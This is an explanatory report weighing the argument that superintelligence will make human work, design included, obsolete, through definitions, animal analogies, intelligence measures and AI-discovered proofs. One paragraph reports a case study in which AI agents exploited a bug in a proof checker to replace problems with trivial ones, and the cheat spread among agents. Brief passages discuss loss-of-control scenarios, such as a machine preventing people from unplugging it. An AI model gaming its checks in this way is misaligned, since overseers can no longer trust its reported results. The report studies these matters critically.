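# Would Superintelligence Make Human Jobs and Design Work Obsolete? The Intelligence-Gap Argument and Its Critics

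## The argument and the terms it uses

The intelligence-gap argument is the claim that an AI system far more intelligent than any human would act in ways people cannot foresee and would leave them no useful work to do. Mathematicians and computer scientists have made versions of it since the 1960s, usually about humanity as a whole. In the 2020s, people also used it to give career advice, including to designers.

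Suppose that in 2026 a designer is planning the next ten years of work. The designer intends to learn the AI tools thoroughly and move from drawing screens to directing the systems that draw them. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, reports a survey of 217 practising designers in which 86% already used AI weekly or daily. A friend tells the designer not to bother, because superintelligence is a few years away and will be better than any person at both designing and directing AI, so the career itself will disappear.

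People give this advice in earnest. Nielsen (2025), in *Use the AI Transition Period to Transition Your Career*, expected superintelligence around 2030, gave designers about five years to change course, and compared an expert in the old methods to a great mammoth hunter when farming began. Michael Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, went further. Dickens told animal charities that were planning AI training for their staff that AI literacy will become "entirely irrelevant" once AI surpasses human workers, and that they should think about superintelligence itself. Mathematicians are worried too. Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many younger researchers wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense.

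### AGI, superintelligence and compute

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they have since revised, with the median human as the benchmark. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because today's models already are. "Human-level" is therefore a more accurate description of what such a system does worst than of what it does best.

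El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, set a different bar for AGI, defining it as an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. They also complain that authors often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Their own definition makes this easy to do, because a machine that could do whatever any human can do, from proving theorems to drawing typefaces, would already outclass every individual who has ever lived. AGI in this sense is nearly superintelligence already, so the claim that one soon follows the other is close to true by definition. If AGI only has to match the median human, the same claim is a substantial prediction that could turn out to be false.

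The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from getting on with people and judging wisely to doing original science. This definition compares a machine with individual people, but people usually do difficult work together. A machine that was better than any single engineer might still be worse at designing aircraft than an aircraft manufacturer.

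Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this on virtually every kind of task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off, the standard would rise whenever human tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

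Because the cut-off is 2010, a system could beat tens of thousands of experts using the tools available then and still do better work with help from people who have the AI tools of 2030. This possibility matters a good deal to designers.

How close AI is to superintelligence depends partly on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which also counts gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. They give several examples of what this growth has made possible by late 2026. AI has constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It has found nearly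 a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. It has also translated a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues still do not consider current models general enough to count as AGI.

### The human obsolescence test

Genewein and colleagues consider a second definition of superintelligence, which bears directly on the designer's worry. Under this definition, an AI system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does alongside a large group of humans, so the humans add nothing. If S(A) is the score of the AI alone, S(H) the score of the humans alone and S(A+H) the score of both together, then ordinary superiority means that S(A) is greater than S(H), while human obsolescence means that S(A+H) is about equal to S(A).

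The first condition does not imply the second. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) considers a simple case in which a human and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions and attach a confidence score to every answer. Whether the pair does better than the AI alone depends largely on error correlation, the degree to which the two miss the same questions. Suppose the AI gets 95 questions out of 100 right and the human only 80. If the human is right on three of the AI's five misses, and the confidence scores show whom to trust on each question, the pair can reach 98. If the human also misses all five, the human adds nothing. The human can contribute less as the AI improves, since an AI that errs once in a thousand questions leaves only one to correct. Design briefs are not yes-or-no questions, but a weaker partner can still help with them by getting right some of what the stronger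 one gets wrong.

Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than their main definition, possibly much higher, because people working with AI may keep contributing long after AI alone has surpassed the tens of thousands of experts. They also think it invites the mistaken conclusion that humans would be obsolete. Even if humans could contribute no cognitive work to a powerful system, they would still be needed to use it for results that humans find useful and worthwhile.

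The second reason is correct, but it is less reassuring for working designers than it may seem. A design studio also needs clients who know what they want, but it doesn't pay them a salary. People could likewise remain necessary as the source of purposes even if no one will hire them.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI systems far above human level are possible.
2. They would arrive soon after human-level systems.
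3. Humans could not predict what they would do.
4. They would do every task better than humans, including designing things and directing AI.
5. Nobody needs a worker whom something else outperforms at everything.

Conclusion: human-level work, design work included, becomes obsolete.

The prediction of a quick arrival (premise 2) goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, and the idea that greater intelligence defeats human foresight (premise 3) owes most to the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Premise 2 makes the argument relevant to career choices, because without it the other four premises could all be true and the designer could still finish a full career before they mattered.

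The most important part of premise 4 is its claim about directing AI, because the designer's plan already concedes that AI will draw the screens. In *Mentally preparing for the age of superintelligence*, a developer who sells code for a living asks why humans would guide the AIs if the AIs are better at that too. If AI is better at every level, there is no obvious way to defend the usual consolation that people will move up a level and supervise.

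Premise 5 is a general claim about economics, not about AI. People who state the argument often leave it out because it sounds like common sense.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

People who make the argument tend to shift between three conclusions: that nobody can predict the future, that human labour will lose its value, and that humans will lose control. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and has more than 71,000 signatories, lists economic obsolescence, loss of control and extinction as distinct concerns. The three conclusions deserve separate treatment because someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

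Unpredictability follows from premises 1 and 3, that such systems are possible and that people could not foresee what they do, without any premise about wages or tasks. It fits badly with the forecast that design careers will vanish, because anyone who holds that nothing after superintelligence is foreseeable cannot consistently predict unemployment. Dickens avoids this inconsistency by limiting what is unpredictable. People cannot predict which strategies AGI would come up with, just as those who lose to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves, but they can predict that AGI would speed up almost all kinds of work. The argument about jobs needs at most this weaker version of premise 3.

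Labour loses its value only if premises 4 and 5 hold and AI is cheap. A perfectly predictable machine could put designers out of work, and it might not have to be superintelligent. Dickens expects close to 100% unemployment even if AI stops at the level of a human in the 99th percentile, though he offers no economic model for that figure. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that more advanced systems may need far more compute, which would slow the fall in cost.

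People would lose control only if the systems pursued aims other than the ones people give them, or if people handed over decisions and could not take them back. None of the five premises includes either condition. Nielsen accepts nearly all the rest of the argument. In 2025 he counted judgment among the skills that would stay human, but a year later he expected AI to have better judgment than people by 2030. He still thinks people will remain in charge, because evolution gave animals the drive to dominate, while AI, which people designed, has no such drive and will do as it is told.

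That inference is weak. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. No one had told the agents to cheat, and they needed no survival instinct to do it. The stakes were far lower than the loss of a civilisation, but the case shows that an AI without evolved drives won't necessarily do what it is told.

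Dickens allows for a future in which humans keep control but AGI does most of the work, which would end most careers. Conversely, AI systems could conceivably run the economy and still find it worthwhile to hire people.

### Where the critics aim

Few critics reject every premise. Klainerman accepts that AI can prove hard theorems, but denies that this shows it can invent new concepts (premise 4) or keep improving itself without human help (premise 2). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose "normal technology" view is that AI will change the economy over decades, disputes the same two premises by looking at what happens outside the laboratory. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan points out that a new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials however quickly someone thinks of it. Narayanan also argues that the important comparison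 is between people using AI and AI acting alone, which is the same comparison the obsolescence test makes, and treats it as a contest that people could win.

A more common reply to premise 4 is that automating routine tasks shifts people into more creative or judgment-heavy work. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, finds 17 speakers who argue this. The reply has force if AI does only the routine tasks, but if AI is also better than people at the creative work, the reply assumes without argument that people will still be needed for it.

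Economists mostly dispute premise 5. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which human specialists still find work alongside artificial superintelligence, because leaving them idle would mean buying more costly AI inputs to replace them. Human coordinators do badly in the mixed human-AI firm, since AI coordinates better. If the model is right, the friend's conclusion is wrong, and the designer's plan to give up the craft and direct machines may be wrong too.

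Fewer people reject premise 3 outright. Forecasters who extrapolate from past models have often predicted the performance of larger ones well, though Genewein and colleagues warn that such extrapolations quickly become very uncertain. The objection to premise 1 is more philosophical. Calling a system "far above human level" assumes a scale with a definite human level on it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) disputes that assumption, arguing that people differ widely in education, culture and tools, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks rather than a fixed amount of general ability.

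## The comparison with cats and humans

A mind that people could neither predict nor help is hard to picture, so defenders of premises 3 and 4 often compare people to animals, commonly house cats. A cat can learn a lot about its owner, such as which cupboard the food comes from, what a suitcase in the hall means, and how early miaowing gets results. But it cannot grasp what a mortgage is, although its home depends on one, and it experiences a vaccination only as a cold table and a needle. If the city builds a road behind the garden, the road may well kill the cat, and no explanation would let the cat understand the plan, let alone object to it. If a superintelligence were to people as an owner is to a cat, people could contribute no more to its plans than cats can to city planning, and the friend's advice to the designer would look like common sense.

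### Who used which animal

Elon Musk is the best-known source for the cat comparison. At the Code Conference in California in June 2016, he said that any rate of advance in AI would leave people far behind. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* gives the fullest wording, in which people would be so far below the AI that each would be "a pet basically. Like a house cat". Musk offered this as the benign scenario. Both ScienceAlert and Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'* quote him as adding that he didn't love the idea. He then argued for a brain implant that would give people an "AI layer" of their own. According to *Code Conference (2016)* on Musk Wiki, an online catalogue of his interviews, the organisers published a video but no transcript, so the quotations come from journalists who transcribed them. The remark is genuine, but Musk was explaining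 how people might avoid this outcome, not making a forecast about jobs.

Two years later, Musk guessed that the ratio of intelligence between AI and people would be like that "between a person and a cat, maybe bigger", as Piper (2018) reports in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*. It isn't clear what units such a ratio would use, and some researchers deny that cats, people and machines belong on one scale. Musk was not the first to talk about pets. A year before the conference, Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reported that Steve Wozniak expected people to become the pets of robots.

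Writers have used other animals to support other conclusions. In the Forbes article *The Road to Superintelligence* (2025), Calum Chace uses chimpanzees to make a point about power. He writes that there are more than eight billion people and fewer than half a million chimpanzees, and that people alone determine what happens to the chimpanzees. He concludes that by creating superintelligence, people are turning themselves into chimpanzees. Yet the article defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any cognitive task an adult human can and is dramatically better in some areas, such as reading speed and arithmetic. A gap like the one between people and chimpanzees would require a much stronger system than that. Vernor Vinge made a similar point about power in 1993, writing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

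The ant comparison owes much of its popularity to a 2016 TED talk by the writer Sam Harris. He used it to illustrate indifference, since people do not hate ants but destroy them without a second thought when they want to put up a building. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, compared people to toddlers instead, suggesting in 2025 that AI might one day control them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compares people to "children in a playground" because they are not paying attention to the danger. His comparison is not about intelligence, so citing him for Hinton's version misreads him.

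Most of these comparisons are about power, and people can lose power without becoming useless. To support the claim about work, a comparison has to show that people could not understand what a superintelligence was doing or improve on it.

### What puts the cat in its position

Written as an argument from analogy, the comparison goes like this:

1. A cat is far less intelligent than a person.
2. For that reason, it cannot follow the decisions that shape its life, or help to make them.
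3. A person would be far less intelligent than a superintelligence, in the same way.
4. So a person could not follow a superintelligence's decisions, or help to make them.

The comparison depends on the phrases "for that reason" and "in the same way". A cat differs from its owner in at least four respects: it reasons less well, has no language, has no cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up as each generation adds to what earlier ones worked out), and depends on its owner for food and shelter. If the cat's troubles come mainly from lacking something that people would still have, the analogy is weak however large the gap in intelligence is.

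Dependence explains the least, because it makes a lack of understanding more dangerous but doesn't cause it. A feral cat that lives on mice depends on nobody and still doesn't understand what a mortgage is. A patient on an operating table depends completely on a surgeon whose work the patient cannot follow, but the patient chose the operation, could have asked for a second opinion and can sue afterwards.

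Weaker reasoning does not fully explain why cats don't understand mortgages or vaccines. People born 30,000 years ago didn't understand them either, though as far as anyone can tell their brains were much the same as those of people born today. A baby from that time who grew up in present-day Lisbon would presumably learn about both at school, while a kitten raised in the same flat would not, because it can't take in what others have already worked out. Doing so requires language and enough reasoning power to use it.

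People would still have that ability in a world with superintelligence, and they would have far more to take in. A cat in 2026 has better food and medicine than a cat in 1826, but it can't use anything other cats have discovered since.

One possible reply is that a superintelligence might have some ability that is as basic to its thinking as language is to ours, and that people lack as completely as cats lack language. Nobody can rule out such an ability or describe it. But the example of the cat gives no reason to expect one, so its existence has to be added as a further premise.

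### How large the gap could be

A more concrete case for a large gap starts from the differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. AI can take in and produce information faster, and current language models can read several books in seconds. It can think faster, by running each step more quickly or by working on many lines of thought at once. Its memory can be far larger, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. It can also move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running.

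The other two advantages, exact copying and shared experience, have no close human equivalent. An AI system's operators can copy everything it has learned along with its code. A firm could train one specialist, start a million copies on Monday and stop them on Friday without losing anything. The copies can also pool their experience, because identical systems can average the changes that learning makes to each one. People have to pass on what they know by talking and writing, and most of it gets lost. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, computers could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

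Brains have some advantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep abstractions because they can exchange so little information, which forces them to work out what matters. A machine without this bottleneck might never need to. Genewein and colleagues still think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They add that physics and the difficulty of some computations would limit even a superintelligence.

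The advantages on DeepMind's list are differences of quantity (more speed, more memory, more copies), unlike the difference between a cat and its owner. A cat that lived for ten thousand years and never forgot anything would still not understand a mortgage, whereas a person with the same advantages could probably get through most of a university library. The list therefore gives good reasons to expect an enormous gap in output between AI and humans, but much weaker reasons to expect one in what each can understand. A gap in output alone may still be enough to threaten people's careers.

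### Ants that give instructions

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it did exactly what they told it to do. It would probably have options that no human could have imagined, and human concepts would fit those options badly. Since no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer illustrates the problem with fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow got to serve them.

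In the opening memoir, the humans do only the jobs that ants understand. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so when a disease breaks out they can only watch the colonies die. In another memoir, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants so that they can spear them. The ants could not have predicted this and cannot understand it afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

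Tighter rules stop the farming but also prevent most of the help humans could have given the ants. Humans who are allowed only to pass on information can tell the ants where the food and the predators are, but they can't explain a fungus. If they are allowed to act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the nest, but they can't develop an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to send some of them away at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop in fast-forward. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same kind of creature.

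This is a problem for the designer's plan, since directing an AI means telling it what to do. The friend had argued that AI would be better at directing, but Conitzer's argument suggests that people might direct badly even if the AI left that job to them. The argument applies most clearly to open-ended goals such as keeping a population healthy, where the best option may involve something nobody has a word for. Many design briefs are narrower. If the goal is for a tired commuter to buy a ticket without help, the AI may use a method nobody understands, but the commuter will still know whether it worked. Pet-food makers rely on cats for a similar judgment. They let the cats choose between two bowls, which no food chemist can do for them, though this kind of judging would not give people much of a career.

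Conitzer considers a related possibility, in which an AI far surpasses people in every area but has no access to what being human feels like. People would then have information that the AI needed and could not work out for itself.

The argument assumes that people would compare to a superintelligence roughly as ants compare to people. Conitzer acknowledges this, and suspects that many researchers who work on getting AI to follow human wishes have a weaker kind of system in mind. He also assumes that people do not merge with machines, which rules out the remedy Musk proposed with his house cat comparison.

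### What cats never had

People build AI, educate it and choose its goals, or at least try to, whereas cats did none of this with humans. Conitzer acknowledges this difference but sets it aside because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. The difference matters much more for the wider comparison, because developers decide what a system learns from, can run it through the same test a thousand times, and can keep it off the market if they dislike the results. They also train it on human writing, which Genewein and colleagues think gives large models at least some grasp of human abstractions.

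This advantage could shrink. If AI systems design their successors, people will be one step removed from designing the newest system, and later many steps removed. Conitzer discusses an AI that is not superintelligent but can build a system that is. He expects that this AI would know about as little as people do about how the world looks to its creation.

For now, computers also depend on people for electricity, whereas people have never depended on cats for it. This difference will last only while people run the power stations. Motherboard reports that the science broadcaster Bill Nye said somebody always has to shovel the coal for a computer, and could stop. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson replied that the worry is about a machine that prevents people from unplugging it. Nye wondered how it would do so and thought the problem looked solvable.

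A deeper objection comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". He draws an analogy with computers. Above a fairly low threshold of complexity, any computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that explanation has a similar threshold, which humans have crossed and cats have not. Humans can therefore in principle understand anything that can be explained, using pen, paper and machines to make up for the brain's limited speed and memory. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could think faster than humans, but it could not surpass them in the way that humans surpass cats.

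Conitzer considers a view much like this without naming Deutsch. On this view, a superintelligence might understand every topic only as well as a very talented person could just about understand one after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI, so people could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, and warns that a century of work on quantum physics has not given people a good intuition for it. This example is weaker than it looks, because people can explain and use a great deal of quantum theory without that intuition. Physicists calculate with it to many decimal places, and engineers use it to build lasers.

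Time is the bigger difficulty. Suppose Deutsch is right, and a new transport plan rests on forty ideas that each take a gifted person twenty years to learn. The city council could understand the plan in principle, but not before it has to vote. Similarly, an employer has little reason to prefer a designer who would need decades to understand a product to one who never could. Deutsch's argument replaces a gap in ability with a gap in speed, and some of the clearest machine advantages on DeepMind's list are in speed.

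### A proof that people could improve

A case from October 2026 gives some evidence about how long it takes people to catch up with a machine. It concerns two well-known problems in computer science, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n². All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had sped both up slightly but had never lowered the exponents, and most had come to believe that nobody could. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that calls both conjectures widely believed, partly because many people had tried and failed.

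*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves both conjectures with an algorithm that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The speedup has no practical use yet. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone cuts the running time by only about 1%, and the hidden constants are enormous. But researchers had based conclusions about dozens of other problems on the belief that the conjectures were true.

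Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read it all.

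3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes all the entries by splitting the task into a branching tree of smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unneeded entries, and most of the proof goes into showing that this leaves few enough branches. Researchers had worked out the links from 3SUM and shortest paths to the table problem years earlier, to show that the table problem was hard. Because it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same links now give faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

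Cats can't check, simplify or extend human work, but people have done all three with a model's algorithm. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They had tried similar approaches before, with different algebraic identities, and failed. They replaced one of the model's steps with results that other researchers had already published, and rewrote the argument so that non-experts could follow it. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure for looking up single entries on demand, and used it to refute parts of three more conjectures. They left out some slightly faster versions because these were much more complicated.

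The case shows that people can be outperformed without being in the cat's position. On this problem, the model did what the field had failed to do for decades, and within weeks Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the result well enough to extend it. But this does not show that the model needed them. They used the public version of Claude throughout, for writing, checking details and some of the faster algorithms. Nobody reports asking the internal model to tidy and extend the result alone, which is the comparison needed for the human obsolescence test.

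People do not always understand such results so quickly. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared on 27 October and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. An internal Claude model discovered this result too. The site that hosts the paper labelled the text as primarily AI-generated and put the level of human understanding at "some parts". A computer had already checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify, so people could be sure the theorem was true while they still did not understand parts of the argument. A cat could not get that assurance, but this case is a little closer to the cat's situation than the 3SUM case is.

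Neither result is strong evidence about systems that are much further ahead. The 3SUM algorithm used a human paper from 1982 and links that human researchers had built, so the people who read it already knew most of the concepts. A system that had spent the equivalent of centuries developing its own mathematics might produce work with no familiar concepts for people to start from. Mathematics is also unusually easy for the weaker partner, because a proof doesn't change while people study it and Lean can check it for them. A city plan doesn't come with a proof, and the road may be built before people understand the plan.

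## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Talking about an intelligence "gap" implies that cats, humans and superintelligence sit at increasingly high points on a single scale. If so, it seems natural to ask how wide the gap is and when AI will cross it. But if there are many kinds of ability and no single scale fits them all, "far more intelligent than humans" may have no definite meaning, and premise 1 would at least need rewording.

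### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, drew a well-known version of the scale in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that people usually picture intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they only deal socially with other people. His own scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. If he is right, an AI that reached the level of an ordinary person would need only a small improvement to match Einstein, and there would be no reason for progress to stop at that level.

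The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. He and Yudkowsky were probably measuring different things. Yudkowsky's distances are differences in brain design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* measures performance and finds that the human range is large compared with the space below it. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, with bodies of nearly the same design. AI Impacts also notes that a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a living one, so similar designs can perform very differently.

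For a question about jobs, performance is a better measure than brain anatomy, because a client choosing between two designers doesn't care that their brains have the same structures.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Ranking intelligence by performance requires deciding which tasks count and by how much. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the DeepMind report on superintelligence, gave the most ambitious answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which counts every task that a computer could set.

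In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. They define an agent's intelligence as

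$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.

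The formula is a weighted sum of the agent's performance on all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a 10-bit task counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit task. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58.

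Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever action has earned the most reward so far would score higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans accordingly.

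So a single ranking of all possible agents does exist, because the measure gives every agent one number. But no program can work out that number, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and develops an approximation. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses. But they could not say where humans rank, so the measure cannot show how far above humans an AI is.

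The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, or in the theory the "reference machine" that runs the programs, because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. Switching reference machines changes each length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

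Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their proof uses a machine on which a certain environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural but report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural.

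Even with a sensible machine, the score would be a poor guide to job performance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A computer uses about 100 bits to store a twelve-letter word. Any realistic description of a design job would be far longer, so being good at the job would hardly affect the score.

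Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score as a continuum on which to place AGI and superintelligence, rather than literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. This makes the measure more relevant to work, but people then have to decide which tasks are of interest and how much to weight each one.

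### Squirrels, calculators and strange intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further in *The AI Cargo Cult* and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it has put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. A calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind, each better than people at some things, and predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

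Kelly's main reason is that engineers always face trade-offs, so nobody can build a mind that is best at everything. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) supports part of this with a theorem. If a developer has a fixed training budget, improving one ability can come at the expense of others, unless the abilities share enough structure for progress in one to help the rest. Both conditions weaken Kelly's conclusion, because training budgets have been growing fast and many abilities share structure, as reading does with law and cookery. Trade-offs also don't stop a new design from beating an old one on every count. Laptop makers still trade weight against battery life, yet a good laptop from 2026 is faster and lighter than one from 1996 and runs for longer. Trade-offs would keep AI from surpassing the human brain on every count only if the brain were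 already close to the best possible design, and Kelly offers no evidence for that beyond asking why humans couldn't already be at the maximum.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to the informal idea behind the Legg-Hutter formula. They accept that intelligence can be more or less general, and that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. But they deny that anyone can non-arbitrarily reduce intelligence to a single number. Suppose Model X sorts all mental tasks into types, weights the types and gives some system an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

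They call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same field. AI could therefore become superhuman in many areas without first resembling a person, and anyone who waits for that resemblance as a warning may miss the change. They also conclude that a single silly error proves little. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions.

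Their argument against a single number is strong, and Leike and Hutter's theorem gives it mathematical support. Their forecast is weaker. They expect humans to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. Different architectures are a good reason to expect different strengths, but they do not show that anybody will pay for the strengths humans keep.

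### When the weights stop mattering

This example uses invented scores out of 100 to show when the objection works and when it fails. A and C are AI systems, and B is a human designer.

| | A (AI) | B (human) | C (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing screens | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Writing code | 95 | 40 | 97 |
| Interviewing users | 40 | 80 | 88 |
| Settling disputes with clients | 35 | 70 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | 88.75 |
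| Average with weights of 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% | 48.5 | 70 | 84.4 |

With equal weights, A is slightly ahead of B. If interviews and disputes count for 40% each, B is far ahead. Neither set of weights is the true one, so nobody can say whether A or B is more intelligent until somebody says what the work requires. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases like this. The rule for combining scores can also matter. If a project is only as good as its weakest part, B beats A by 40 to 35 without any weights.

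C beats both of them on every task, so its lowest score is higher, and so is its average, however the tasks are weighted. The same would be true with two thousand tasks. C therefore outperforms B even without a single scale of intelligence, and the existence of many dimensions does not protect human workers if AI leads on all the ones that matter for work.

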